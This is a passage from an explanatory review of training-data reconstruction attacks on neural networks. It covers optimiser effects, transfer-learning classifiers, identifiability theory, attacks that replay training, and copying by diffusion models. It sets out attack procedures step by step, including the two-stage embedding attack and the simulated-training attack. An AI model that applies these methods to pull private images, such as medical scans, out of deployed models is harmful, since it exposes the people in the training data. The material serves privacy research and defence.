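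Adam's equations also become fewer as training proceeds, because keeping the largest weight small tends to push many weights up to that same size. Each weight tied for the maximum gives only a condition on its sign instead of an equation. Under an assumption that rules out certain special cases, the number of remaining equations is at most the number of margin images. For CIFAR-10, that is at most one equation for every 3,073 unknowns.

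The other factor, which the paper calls reachability, is how quickly training approaches the direction in which the equation holds. In the main experiments, SGD took a million iterations to reach roughly the training loss that Adam and Muon reached within 10,000. SGD has the most informative equation but takes the longest to satisfy it. The paper therefore predicts that, in practice, training images would be easiest to recover from Muon networks and hardest from Adam networks, and that SGD networks would catch up with Muon networks given enough training.

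The tests used networks with two layers of 1,000 units, trained on 500 images. Each candidate reconstruction was paired with at most one training image, and the SSIM of the best 30 pairs was averaged. The table gives this average without any image prior, then with three priors combined.

| Task | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two classes | 0.346 / 0.451 | 0.249 / 0.266 | 0.431 / 0.660 |
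| CIFAR-10, two classes | 0.229 / 0.254 | 0.138 / 0.238 | 0.551 / 0.619 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 0.383 / 0.434 | 0.207 / 0.260 | 0.534 / 0.580 |

The order is as predicted on all three tasks. With every optimiser, the recognisable reconstructions were of images on or near the margin.

In the Muon networks, however, Muon trained only the matrix between the two hidden layers, and SGD trained the first and last layers. SGD therefore trained about three quarters of the weights in the CIFAR-10 networks, and the attacker could use SGD's more informative equation for those weights. The high scores may be due in large part to the combination of fast training and a first layer that still obeys the SGD equation, so they don't show how easily an attacker could recover images from a network trained entirely with Muon.

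The score for SGD on two-class CIFAR-10 is also surprisingly low. Buzaglo and colleagues found 40 images with an SSIM above 0.4 in a network of the same design, so their best 30 must have averaged more than 0.4. They chose the best match for each image from the candidates of about 100 runs, which can give higher scores than pairing candidates and images one to one. The scores in the table are useful for comparing optimisers, but not for comparing this attack with earlier ones.

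To remove the difference in training time, Habani and colleagues retrained their two-class CIFAR-10 networks until the training loss was below 10<sup>−8</sup>. The next table gives the average SSIM of the best 30 pairs for these networks, with a prior on the pixel range.

| Hidden layers | Training images | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000-1000 | 50 | 0.449 | 0.181 | 0.585 |
| 1000-1000 | 100 | 0.623 | 0.149 | 0.698 |
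| 1000-1000 | 500 | 0.234 | 0.137 | 0.613 |
| 1000-1000 | 1,000 | 0.300 | 0.120 | 0.419 |
| 100-100 | 500 | 0.175 | 0.084 | 0.183 |
| 1000-500-100 | 500 | 0.417 | 0.123 | 0.423 |
| 1000-500-100-50 | 500 | 0.394 | 0.155 | 0.424 |

At 100 images, SGD nearly catches up with Muon. At 500 images, it is within 0.03 of Muon in three of the four networks. The gap is wide in the fourth, the 1000-1000 network, but all three scores in that row match those in the main experiment with the same prior, to the precision given, so they may come from the original networks, in which SGD had not converged. Most of Muon's advantage is probably due to training time, as the authors predicted, though a gap of 0.12 remains at 1,000 images.

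Adam has by far the lowest scores throughout, and Habani and colleagues suggest that the choice of optimiser could be a practical way to protect privacy. They give no formal guarantee, and their analysis covers only attacks that rely on the stationarity equation. It also assumes that the small constant Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero is negligible. Late in training, the gradients can become small enough for that constant to dominate, which makes Adam behave more like gradient descent. An attacker could then try SGD's equation on the same network, so it would be premature to switch to Adam as a defence without testing that attack.

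### Image priors

The same experiments show how much the attacker's assumptions about images can raise a score. Habani and colleagues repeated the attacks with penalties on pixels outside the legal range, on differences between neighbouring pixels (to favour smooth images), and on the size of pixel values (to favour dark backgrounds). On MNIST, using all three at once improved Muon's score by 0.229 and SGD's by 0.105, but Adam's by only 0.017. Such assumptions, or priors, help little unless the equation already narrows down the candidate images.

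On two-class CIFAR-10, by contrast, the priors raised Adam's score from 0.138 to 0.238, a larger gain than Muon's, although the weights provide no more information about the images than before. The authors think smoothness simply makes a candidate look more like photographs in general. A rise of 0.1 in SSIM can therefore come from the prior alone, without the attacker having identified any training image. Adam's highest score with any prior, 0.344 on the ten-class task with the smoothness penalty, was not far below the threshold of 0.4.

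### Classifiers built on a pretrained network

Many developers build an image classifier by training only a small MLP on top of a large pretrained network, called the backbone. The backbone turns each of their images into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the MLP is trained on these embeddings. This form of transfer learning suits fields such as medicine, where training images are scarce. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) showed in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* that this approach also makes the attack easier in one respect.

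Each photograph measured 224 by 224 pixels in colour, or 150,528 values, while its embedding had only 768. The small MLP had one hidden layer of 500 units and about 385,000 weights. For 100 training images, the embeddings and multipliers make 76,900 unknowns, or about one for every five weights. Searching for the pixels directly would involve about 15 million unknowns.

The attack has two stages:

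1. Treat the embeddings as the training data and recover them from the MLP's weights with the stationarity equation, in 50 to 100 runs of 500 candidates each.
2. For each recovered embedding, search for an image that the backbone turns into a similar embedding.

The second stage takes about 30 minutes per image and depends on an image prior. For three of the four backbones, Oz and colleagues generated the image by adjusting the weights of an untrained convolutional network, whose outputs tend to look smooth and natural. For CLIP, a backbone trained on pictures and captions, they used a diffusion model that turns embeddings into pictures.

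The experiments used photographs of food, animals and plants. All but one of the classifiers had a test accuracy above 95%, and the other reached 85%, compared with at most 79% for the earlier CIFAR-10 networks. Many of the recovered images clearly resembled a training photograph in content. Two backbones gave the best results, and a third was harder to invert. CLIP gave natural-looking images, but some matched the training photograph only in the kind of object shown.

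Some of this loss happens in the second stage. Even when Oz and colleagues inverted the true embedding of a training photograph, the result differed from the photograph, and reconstructions sometimes looked more like that result than like the original. An embedding may not contain every detail of a picture, so an attacker who recovers it well may still have to rely on the prior for the missing details. The embedding of a medical scan may itself reveal something private.

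The attack worked without unusually long training. For one backbone, the number of well-recovered embeddings began to rise after about 1,000 iterations and levelled off after about 2,000, while test accuracy was still improving slowly up to 10,000. Stopping training when accuracy stops improving would therefore not prevent the attack.

Oz and colleagues also proposed a way for an attacker without the training images to choose which of tens of thousands of candidates to keep, a practical problem earlier attacks had left open. Candidates from different runs that correspond to the same training image tend to be close together, so they grouped 25,000 candidates into 1,000 clusters, averaged each of the 45 largest clusters and inverted only the averages. Many of the resulting images resembled training photographs. The method also found many good reconstructions for a CIFAR-10 network of the kind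 Haim and colleagues attacked, although Oz and colleagues still used the training images to check the results.

The attack worked poorly when the developer trained a single linear layer on the embeddings instead of an MLP, probably because such a layer has few weights. It also did worse with larger training sets and without weight decay. These choices can serve as simple defences, but removing weight decay or shrinking the network can reduce accuracy, and a better attack might get around them.

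### Networks that ignore rotations and reflections

Some networks give the same output for an image and its mirror image, or for all rotations of an image, whatever their weights. Developers use them when orientation carries no information, as in some microscope pictures. Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* that the usual reconstruction attack works badly on these networks.

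If a network cannot distinguish an image from its mirror image, the gradients with respect to the weights are the same for both, so the stationarity equation holds equally well with either. A mirrored photograph reveals as much as the original, but the search often ends near the average of the two, which can be harder to recognize. A handwritten 3 averaged with its mirror image, for instance, looks rather like an 8.

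Part of the reason is that a perfectly symmetric candidate stays symmetric under ordinary gradient descent, because when the candidate is its own mirror image, so is each update to its pixels. This doesn't explain why the search drifts towards symmetric candidates from random noise, which Elbaz and colleagues leave open. Results got worse with more symmetries and with larger training sets.

They tried two remedies and measured the results with a structural dissimilarity score, where lower is better. The first pushes each candidate away from its symmetric average during the search. It lowered the average score only from 0.464 to 0.429 on 50 MNIST digits with mirror symmetry, and made the score worse on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The second generates the candidates with an untrained convolutional network, the same kind of prior that Oz and colleagues used. It lowered the MNIST score to 0.285 with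 mirror symmetry, and from 0.471 to 0.314 with eight rotations and reflections. So this kind of symmetry hinders the standard attack, but an attacker with a good prior can undo much of the protection, at least for simple digits.

### The largest training sets so far

The largest training set in these weight-based image reconstructions had 5,000 images, 50 from each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Buzaglo and colleagues used it to train an MLP with two hidden layers of 10,000 units each. The network's weights, about 132 million, give more than eight equations for each of the 15.4 million unknowns, a better ratio than in their networks with 500 images. But only a few dozen of the 5,000 images, around 1%, had a reconstruction with an SSIM above 0.4, and the quality was lower, so making the network wider did not compensate for having more images.

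Oz and colleagues tested their embedding attack with up to 2,000 photographs. They counted an embedding as recovered if its cosine similarity to a candidate was above 0.75, a cut-off they chose because it corresponded roughly to an SSIM of 0.4 for CIFAR-10 images. It is unclear whether this correspondence holds for embeddings, so these counts are not directly comparable with the others.

Computation also limits the attack. According to Habani and colleagues, each step requires a gradient calculation for every candidate. With two candidates per training image and 100,000 steps, one run on 500 images takes 100 million calculations. A run on the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images would take 10 billion, and the network would also have to be much larger. An attacker normally needs many runs to find good settings.

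*ImpMIA* avoids much of this cost by testing a pool of existing images for membership instead of searching for pixels. The images are fixed, so the attacker can calculate each one's gradient $g_i$ in advance, and only the multipliers in

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i$$

are unknown. Each image now adds one unknown instead of 3,073, and the equation is linear. If the pool has fewer images than the network has weights, and no gradient is a combination of the others, there is at most one solution. Training images should receive large multipliers and other images small ones. To keep the calculation manageable, the attack solves the equation separately for blocks of about 150,000 weights and looks for images with consistently high multipliers.

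This made it possible to attack a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with skip connections, trained in the ordinary way on 25,000 images. From a pool of 80,000 that contained the whole training set, the attack identified 1.41% of the CIFAR-10 training images, about 350, before making its first mistake. The best competing method, which trains 256 imitations of the target model, identified 0.17%. In a pool of 250,000, the figures were 0.54% and 0.11%. The competing method was at a disadvantage because its imitations had different training settings from the target, and most of the non-training images in the pool came from a different collection. When the attacker knew the target's settings and the pool was uniform, the competing method did better than *ImpMIA* on CINIC-10, a larger collection of similar pictures, with 5.03% against 2.28%.

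Weight decay did not help this attack. Without it, the attack found a slightly larger share of the CIFAR-10 training images before its first mistake, at 1.62%. In the reconstruction experiments, weight decay may have helped mainly by bringing small networks closer to satisfying the equation, which matters more when the attacker also has to find the pixels.

These results suggest that the weights of a much larger network still satisfy the equation closely enough to single out some training images. Reconstruction at this scale may therefore be hard partly because the images are difficult to search for, and not only because the weights contain too little information. But the attacker in *ImpMIA* can only recognise training images already in the pool. With a tenth of the training set in the pool, the attack did about as well as the best competing methods.

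## Whether the weights determine the training images

An attacker who has no candidate images to test must work out the pixels from the weights. Even a perfect search would fail if several sets of images fitted the weights equally well, because the attacker could not tell which set the developer had used. The training images are identifiable if only one set of images, ignoring their order, is consistent with what the attacker knows.

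### Counting equations and unknowns

The main CIFAR-10 network in the 2022 attack gives about 4.07 million equations, one per weight. Its 500 training images contain 1.54 million unknowns, so there are about 2.7 equations per unknown. Each equation normally removes one degree of freedom, so one would expect a single solution. Shen and colleagues point out that when there are fewer equations than unknowns, the equations alone are generally not enough to recover the images.

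Having more equations than unknowns does not prove that the weights determine the images, however, because some equations may repeat others. For example, x + y = 3, 2x + 2y = 6 and 3x + 3y = 9 are three equations in two unknowns, but any two numbers that add up to 3 solve them. Nonlinear equations can also have several separate solutions, as x² = 4 does. The stationarity equation could have both problems, because it multiplies unknown multipliers by unknown pixels and the same few images appear in every line.

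### Networks with polynomial units

Shen and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer whose units raise their weighted sum to a fixed power, instead of setting negative sums to zero as ReLU units do. Whether the weights determine the margin images depends on that power.

A power of one is the linear case described earlier, in which the weights determine only one overall sum of the images. With a power of two, they determine only the matrix

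$$M = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, x_i x_i^\top,$$

which contains weighted sums of products of two pixel values. Suppose there are two training images of two pixels each, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the same label and multipliers of 1. Then $M$ is the identity matrix. But the images (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) give the identity matrix too, so an attacker could not tell the pairs apart, however many units the network had.

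With a power of three, the relevant sums involve products of three pixel values, which do distinguish the pairs. For example, the cubes of the first pixels add up to 1 for the first pair and 0.216 + 0.512 = 0.728 for the second. Shen and colleagues prove that for powers of three or more, the weights determine every margin image if the images are linearly independent and have length 1, and the network meets a condition on its units.

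The condition comes from how the proof recovers the images. For cubic units, define

$$f(w) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, (w \cdot x_i)^2\, x_i.$$

If unit $j$ has input weights $w_j$ and output weight $a_j$, stationarity requires $w_j = 3 a_j f(w_j)$. The attacker knows $w_j$ and $a_j$, so each unit gives the value of the unknown function $f$ at one point. Each coordinate of $f$ is a quadratic polynomial in $d$ variables, where $d$ is the number of pixel values, so it has $d(d+1)/2$ coefficients. With that many sufficiently different units, the attacker can solve for all the coefficients and then recover the images with an eigenvector calculation.

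For CIFAR-10, the number of units required is at least

$$\frac{3{,}072 \times 3{,}073}{2} = 4{,}720{,}128.$$

Shen and colleagues describe the required width as moderate, but a CIFAR-10 network that wide would have about 14.5 billion weights. Since no more than 3,072 CIFAR-10 images can be linearly independent, there would be at least 1,500 equations for every unknown. MNIST needs 307,720 units, and a fourth power would raise the number of units for CIFAR-10 to 4.8 billion.

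The condition also limits the training set. Stationarity makes every unit's input weights a weighted sum of margin images. If the margin images do not span pixel space, meaning that some possible images are not weighted sums of them, then no unit can supply a value of $f$ outside their span, and the condition fails at any width. The proof also needs the images to be linearly independent, so it covers CIFAR-10 only when there are exactly 3,072 margin images, and it cannot apply to a training set of 500.

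An attacker could get around this by assuming that the images lie in the space spanned by the units' weights, but in a 500-dimensional space the same argument would need at least 125,250 units, still far more than in any network researchers have attacked this way. Shen and colleagues conjecture that some images can be recovered approximately even when the condition fails. They also extend the theorem to units that compute other polynomials of degree three or more, but not to ReLU units, which most of the attacked networks use.

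### Guarantees for very wide networks

Theorists have also studied random-feature models, which keep a random first layer fixed and train only the last. The attacker knows the random layer. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* found that approximate recovery becomes possible when the number of trained weights grows in proportion to the number of images times the number of pixel values in each image, as counting equations and unknowns suggests. It proposed an attack but did not prove that the attack finds the images.

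*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* supplies a proof. It assumes that all images have the same length, that training ends exactly at a minimum, that the attacker solves the search problem exactly, and that the units apply a smooth, bounded function such as tanh. (This excludes both ReLU and the polynomials above.) Pick a distance Δ no larger than the smallest gap between two training images. With high probability, every training image then has a candidate within Δ of it, if the width $p$ satisfies

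$$p \;\ge\; 128\, C^2 M^4\, (2d+1)\, \frac{(S + \hat{S})^4}{c^4} \times \text{a logarithmic factor}.$$

Here $M$ is a bound on a unit's output and $C$ is a constant that depends on Δ. The final weights are a weighted sum of one vector per training image. $S$ is the total size of the coefficients in that sum, $c$ is a lower bound on the size of each coefficient, and $\hat{S}$ is the same total for the attacker's candidates.

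The formula allows a rough estimate of the width needed for a real training set, which the paper doesn't give. With $n$ images, $S$ is at least $n$ times $c$, so the required width grows at least as fast as $d\,n^4$. Doubling the number of images multiplies the required width by at least 16, while the number of pixel values only doubles. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, $d\,n^4$ is about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> before any constants, and no network in the experiments comes near that width. The theorem is good evidence that nothing rules out recovery in principle, but it doesn't help predict when a real attack will work. A developer also couldn't check the condition in advance, because $\hat{S}$ depends on the attacker's solution.

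If the images lie in a known subspace, its dimension replaces $d$ in the formula. Searching only the subspace, as described earlier, roughly halved the network width needed in a test with 100 artificial data points in a 30-dimensional subspace of a 60-dimensional space. Any 100 CIFAR-10 images lie in a subspace of at most 100 dimensions, so the same method works for every training set with fewer images than pixel values per image.

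### False solutions in ReLU networks

*No Prior, No Leakage* reaches a conclusion much less favourable to the attacker. It starts with the real training images and builds other sets that satisfy the same conditions.

The construction depends on which units an image switches on, known as its activation pattern. As long as the pattern stays the same, a ReLU network behaves like a linear one, and the gradient that appears in the stationarity equation has the form

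$$\nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x) = A x + c$$

for a fixed matrix $A$ and vector $c$. This permits two operations on a set of images that solves the equation:

- Merging. If two images have the same label and activation pattern, the attacker can replace them with a weighted average and add up their multipliers. Multipliers of 3 and 1 give a blend of 75% and 25%.
- Splitting. The attacker can replace an image $x$ with two others, $x + s\nu$ and $x - t\nu$, where $\nu$ is any direction and $s$ and $t$ are small enough to preserve the activation pattern and the classification. The first receives the fraction $t/(s+t)$ of the multiplier and the second receives $s/(s+t)$.

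Splitting works because the two displacements cancel. If $s = 2$ and $t = 1$, one third of the multiplier moves two steps along $\nu$ and two thirds move one step back, so the total contribution to the weights is unchanged. Repeating these operations with different directions and distances gives infinitely many solutions.

Merging, at least in its exact form, probably matters less for real images, because two different photographs will seldom switch on exactly the same units out of 1,000. Splitting has no such restriction, but small splits give images close to the original, which would hardly hinder an attacker.

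A stronger result holds when the training images do not span pixel space, because some direction $\nu$ is then perpendicular to all of them. Each unit's input weights are a weighted sum of training images, so $\nu$ is perpendicular to those too, and moving an image along $\nu$ doesn't change any unit's input. The activation pattern therefore stays the same however far the image moves, and the two halves of a split image can move apart without limit. The network's output also stays the same, so every false image still lies on the margin, and an attacker who knew the margin could not use it to reject them. The paper proves this for networks with one hidden layer. The reasoning also holds with more layers, because the later ones depend on the pixels only through the first.

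The assumption is easy to satisfy. Five hundred CIFAR-10 images span at most 500 of 3,072 dimensions, leaving at least 2,572 independent directions in which the weights don't limit a split. Cubic networks have the same weakness, which is why the theorem of Shen and colleagues requires margin images that span the whole space.

A large distance from the training set doesn't guarantee that the images are hidden. Suppose the top-left pixel is black (0) in every MNIST digit of a training set. The attacker can replace any digit with two copies that each take half of its multiplier, one with a corner pixel of 1,000 and the other with −1,000. The conditions still hold, and larger values would move the copies as far from the real digit as one likes. But anyone who knows that pixel values run from 0 to 1 would reject these copies, and the digits are still perfectly legible.

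The first-layer weights can also help to eliminate these solutions. These weights lie in the space that the margin images span, so an attacker who only considers candidates in that space excludes every direction at right angles to the images. The attacker must assume that no part of the images is invisible in the weights, but doesn't need to know what the images show. The remaining solutions are merges and splits inside the space, where the displacement eventually switches a unit on or off.

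### The effect of longer training

*No Prior, No Leakage* also considers a network that misses the stationarity equation by at most ε. If no training image has a component larger than γ along $\nu$, the attacker can move the two halves of a split image at least

$$\min_j \frac{|w_j \cdot x + b_j|}{\varepsilon + \gamma\, |v_j| \sum_i \lambda_i}$$

in either direction, provided the classification does not change. Here $b_j$ is the bias of unit $j$ and $v_j$ its output weight. The numerator is how far the unit is from switching on or off, and the denominator limits how fast a move along $\nu$ can bring it there.

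Longer training reduces ε, so the guaranteed distance grows, and it grows without limit when γ is zero. The paper concludes that networks trained for longer are less susceptible to reconstruction, which contradicts the usual view that the attack needs a network close to a KKT point. It argues that the same holds when the attacker knows roughly how close to the margin the contributing images must lie. That knowledge rules out some splits, but fewer as ε falls.

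The formula gives a distance at which the construction is guaranteed to work, so a smaller distance for a poorly trained network does not mean that fewer false solutions exist. An attacker who must tolerate a larger error ε must also accept more sets of images that fit only roughly. The paper's main experiments vary how much the attacker knows, not how long the network trained.

In actual attacks, longer training has either made no difference or appeared to make reconstruction easier. Haim and colleagues got very similar results after 10,000 and a million epochs, and Habani and colleagues' comparison of optimisers suggests that slow convergence limited recovery from networks trained with SGD. A developer should not rely on longer training as a defence.

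### Whether a search ends at a false solution

Although false solutions exist, a search will not necessarily find them. *No Prior, No Leakage* acknowledges this and reports two experiments that test whether a search does.

In the first experiment, they trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on 500 random points from a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions. They then ran the attack without an image prior, starting the candidates on spheres of various sizes. The final loss was always between 330 and 332, but the best candidates were further from the training points when the starting radius was further from 1. An attacker therefore could not tell from the loss which run had come closest to the training points. However, the experiment does not show that the search reached the false solutions described in the theorem, which fit an exact KKT point with zero loss. The runs may have stalled, or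 the network may still have been some way from a KKT point.

The second experiment used CIFAR-10 and the architecture of Haim and colleagues, with a constant added to every pixel of the training images. The authors obtained the network by a method they call conceptually equivalent to training on shifted images. With a shift of 0.5, the candidates showed only vague features of a few training images. With a shift of 5, the attack failed completely, and many candidates looked like averages of several training images, as one would expect from merging. But a shift of 5 is several times the range of legal pixel values, so the search also had to start very far from the answer and could have failed for that reason even if the solution had been unique.

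The authors suggest that developers could use such a secret shift as a defence, although they acknowledge that an attacker might infer it from the model. Their own formulas suggest how. At a KKT point, the input weights and bias of a first-layer unit are

$$w_j = v_j \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, x_i \quad\text{and}\quad b_j = v_j \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i,$$

where both sums run over the margin images that activate the unit. Dividing $w_j$ by $b_j$ gives a combination of images whose coefficients add up to 1. Adding 5 to every training pixel adds exactly 5 to every such combination, so an attacker could probably estimate the shift from its typical value across 1,000 units and then start the search in the right place.

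Attacks have also succeeded without an image prior. Haim and colleagues recovered all 20 points on their circle this way. Those points span the plane, so no direction is at right angles to all of them. That doesn't explain the results of Habani and colleagues, who also used no prior. The 30 best matches from their Muon networks had an average SSIM of 0.551, even though false solutions must exist for a training set of 500 CIFAR-10 images.

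Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a prior. *No Prior, No Leakage* counts the range of the starting values as part of what the attacker knows. An attack can omit every penalty on the pixels and still start from noise on the right scale, centred on the average image. This favours solutions near the real pixel values over those a thousand units away. The results are therefore compatible. The conditions alone do not single out the training images, but a search that starts at the right scale often ends close to some of them.

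The reconstruction may not end exactly on the training images. Several candidates often converge near the same training image, and the weights allow them to differ from it in opposite directions. This could explain part of the noise that Haim and colleagues saw even in their best reconstructions. If so, averaging the candidates for one image should remove some of the noise, as the clustering method of Oz and colleagues does for embeddings.

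Shen and colleagues rescue stalled candidates with sample splitting, which makes the same kind of split. In an ordinary ReLU network, a small enough split would not change the loss at all. In the attack on such networks, the gain from splitting must therefore come from the smooth curve that replaces the ReLU step, which gives the loss curvature, or from units that switch on or off. Shen and colleagues prove that a search with sample splitting reaches a point where the loss has almost no slope and no strong downward curvature. That point need not be the training set, since a false solution would also meet these conditions.

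According to *No Prior, No Leakage*, Runkel and colleagues found in 2024 that different starting values can lead an attack to plausible images that were never in the training set. This is a bigger problem for an attacker than an absurd pixel value, because the attacker has no obvious reason to reject a plausible image.

### Knowing the initial weights

The answer changes when the attacker also knows a gradient. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (Wang, Lee and Lei, 2023) proves that, under general conditions, a single gradient computed at a randomly chosen network can be enough to recover a batch of training images. The network need not have been trained. One advantage over a trained model is that random weights point in all directions, while the weights at a KKT point lie in the span of the margin images.

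Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reconstruction Attacks with the Neural Tangent Kernel and Dataset Distillation*, gave their attacker both the initial weights $\theta_0$ and the final weights $\theta_f$. They assumed squared error and nearly linear training, which means that each image's gradient hardly changes as the weights move. Very wide networks behave in this way. All the steps that an image contributes then point in the same direction, so they add up to one gradient times one number:

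$$\theta_f - \theta_0 = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta_0; x_i).$$

The equation looks like the stationarity equation, but it includes every training image that the network did not fit from the start, not only those on the margin. The number $\lambda_i$, which can be negative, is the error on image $i$ summed over all of training, so it is large for images the network was slow to learn.

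Loo and colleagues prove that for an infinitely wide network and images of length 1, any set of candidates that satisfies this equation exactly is the entire training set. In that limit, the loss becomes a distance between two weighted collections of images, which is zero only when the collections are the same. The finite-width guarantee for random-feature models adapts this proof. False solutions disappear because infinitely many random units cover every direction, so moving a candidate at all switches some unit on or off and changes the gradient. A finite network has gaps between the points where units switch, and small splits within a gap don't change the gradient.

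The experiments used MLPs with two hidden layers of 256 to 4,096 units, trained on 20 to 500 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks had standard initial weights, and the reconstruction used twice as many candidate images as training images, with no penalty on the pixels. The best reconstructions from the widest networks looked the same as the training images, apart from a little noise. Narrower networks had a fairly sharp limit on how many images could be reconstructed well. With 1,024 units per layer and 200 MNIST digits, the quality dropped severely after about 80 images. Forcing the training to be exactly linear raised the number of good reconstructions, and the average error was strongly correlated with how far training had departed from linear.

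Images with large values of $|\lambda_i|$, which tend to be outliers, were easier to recover. The correlations between $|\lambda_i|$ and reconstruction error ranged from −0.44 to −0.75. Removing these images from the training set doesn't stop the attack. Starting with 900 CIFAR-10 images, Loo and colleagues repeatedly deleted the 20 that were easiest to recover and retrained a smaller network on the rest. Each time, the attack recovered other images, with increasing quality.

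Sample splitting improved this attack too. Shen and colleagues tried it on networks trained on 100 images and examined 25 images that had passed a quality threshold before or after splitting. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, 21 of the 25 got better scores. Poorly reconstructed CIFAR-10 images hardly changed. Splitting also helped when the attack started with fewer candidates than there were training images, because it could add the missing ones.

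Loo and colleagues say that the attack is useless against a network trained from scratch if the attacker doesn't have its initial weights. The realistic target is a public model that a developer has trained further on a few images. They attacked a ResNet-18 trained this way and recovered some training images from three small datasets, but the quality was limited.

### Replaying the training run

Deep networks do not train linearly. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Dynamics to Reconstruct Training Data from Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well each image's gradients at different times in training point in the same direction, where 1 means perfect agreement. MLPs scored between 0.91 and 0.95, and a ResNet-18 scored 0.60. For such a network, one gradient per image is a poor summary of the training run, so their attack repeats the whole run:

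1. Fill a set of candidate images with noise and give them random labels, with equal numbers in each class.
2. Train a copy of the network on the candidates, starting from the known initial weights.
3. Compare the direction of the total change in the copy's weights with the change in the target model's weights.
4. Adjust the pixels to bring the two directions closer together, with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, and repeat.

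The table gives the average SSIM that Tian and colleagues report for this attack and two others on CIFAR-10 images. The ResNet-18 networks started from pretrained weights.

| Target model | Training images | Buzaglo and colleagues | Loo and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 100 | 0.143 | 0.138 | 0.337 |
| ResNet-18 | 20 | 0.048 | – | 0.314 |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 0.030 | 0.077 | 0.198 |
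| ResNet-18 | 120 | – | – | 0.120 |

The new attack clearly outperforms the two older ones under these conditions, which do not suit the older attacks. Buzaglo and colleagues' method needs small initial weights or weight decay, and Loo and colleagues' works best on wider networks with low learning rates. All the average SSIM scores are below 0.4, but Tian and colleagues judged nearly all the images from the two smaller ResNet sets to be high quality, and about 80 of the 120 in the largest set to be recovered.

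The attack gets worse as the training set grows, and it is limited to around 100 images, partly because the computer has to keep the entire simulated training run in memory. Counting equations and unknowns would suggest that a set this small is easy to reconstruct, because a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and 120 CIFAR-10 images have fewer than 370,000 pixel values.

The attacker does not need to know every detail of the original training. With 60 training images and a true batch size of 20, guesses of 12 and 32 worked about as well as the correct value, as long as the attacker chose a suitable learning rate for each. The loss after the first 50 steps of the attack was a good guide to the learning rate. So different training settings can lead to nearly the same final weights from the same images.

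The number of candidates matters more. Tian and colleagues trained a ResNet on 40 images and attacked it with only 20 candidates. At least one result looked like two frogs from the training images fused together. Loo and colleagues had earlier used 20 candidates for 500 images, and most of their reconstructions looked like averages of a class. But the loss in the ResNet attack stayed around 0.2, whereas good reconstructions had a loss below 0.1, so the attacker could tell that something was wrong. With 60 candidates, the loss fell to about 0.08 and the attack recovered the 40 images. The 20 surplus candidates had much less influence on the simulated training, with an average total gradient of 0.55 compared with 1.55 for the others. An attacker who doesn't know the size of the training set should therefore start with too many candidates and discard those with little influence.

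Even this attack relies partly on assumptions about images. The average SSIM for 20 training images was 0.184 without the penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels and 0.314 at the best penalty strength. A penalty 25 times as strong as the best one lowered the average to 0.226 and blurred the pictures.

Tian and colleagues also started the search from photographs instead of noise. The main object in each training image was recognisable in the reconstruction, but the background kept traces of the starting picture. One cat's background came out too bright because the search had started from a picture of a white dog. Tian and colleagues suggest that the classifier depends mainly on the object, so that changes in the background have little effect on the gradients. In this network, the weights seem to have determined the animals much better than the backgrounds. An attacker without the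 training set can look for such differences by repeating the attack from several starting pictures and checking which parts of the result stay the same. However, a part may also stay the same because the image prior favours it.

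## Recovering training images from generative models

An attacker may be able to recover training images from an image generator by sampling enough pictures, without solving any equations and often without access to the weights. The hard part is deciding which pictures are copies of training images.

### Why sampling can return a training image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from its training images. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the network is flexible enough to recover the originals with the smallest possible squared error. For a noisy input $y$, it would then return a weighted average of the training images:

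$$D(y) = \sum_i w_i\, x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\|y - x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|y - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}}.$$

Suppose a training set has two images, and $y$ is at distance 1 from one and distance 2 from the other. With $\sigma = 2$, the closer image gets 59% of the weight and the result is a blend. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the closer image gets 99.8%. Sampling starts with a lot of noise and ends with almost none, so a perfectly trained generator would produce only training images.

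Real generators produce new pictures because they don't reach this minimum. In *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three networks on ten points drawn from a two-dimensional bell curve. A large MLP reproduced the ten points, and a small one produced points near them. A network that could represent only a bell curve produced new points spread over the whole curve.

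Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn from training images less directly, because their generator never receives the images, only feedback from the network that evaluates its output. GANs can still reproduce training images, though experiments suggest they do so less often.

### Copying without an attack

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, looked for copies among ordinary outputs. They counted an output as copied if it contained a foreground or background object that also appeared in a training image, identical except for small changes such as flips. Pixel distances miss many such copies because the object may have moved or be in a new scene.

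Somepalli and colleagues used copy-detection features, which are embeddings from a network trained to give similar embeddings to a picture and altered versions of it. They measured the similarity of two pictures by the dot product of their embeddings. They tested ten networks on ten collections, some of which they made by pasting objects from one photograph into another. A network called SSCD, built for copy detection, did best on the artificial collections.

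A single score for the whole picture works poorly for an output that combines a car from one photograph with a tree from another. The output should be close to both photographs, but two pictures that are both close to a third must also be fairly close to each other, so the unrelated photographs would count as similar. Somepalli and colleagues also tried splitting each embedding into chunks, comparing corresponding chunks and keeping the highest similarity.

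They then compared generators trained on 300, 3,000 and 30,000 celebrity faces, using 10,000 outputs from each. With 300 faces, most outputs were extremely similar to a training image. With 3,000, clear copies were infrequent. With 30,000, the outputs were about as similar to their nearest training images as the training images were to one another. They also sampled 1,000 pictures in each of 100 classes from a generator trained on ImageNet and found no significant copying.

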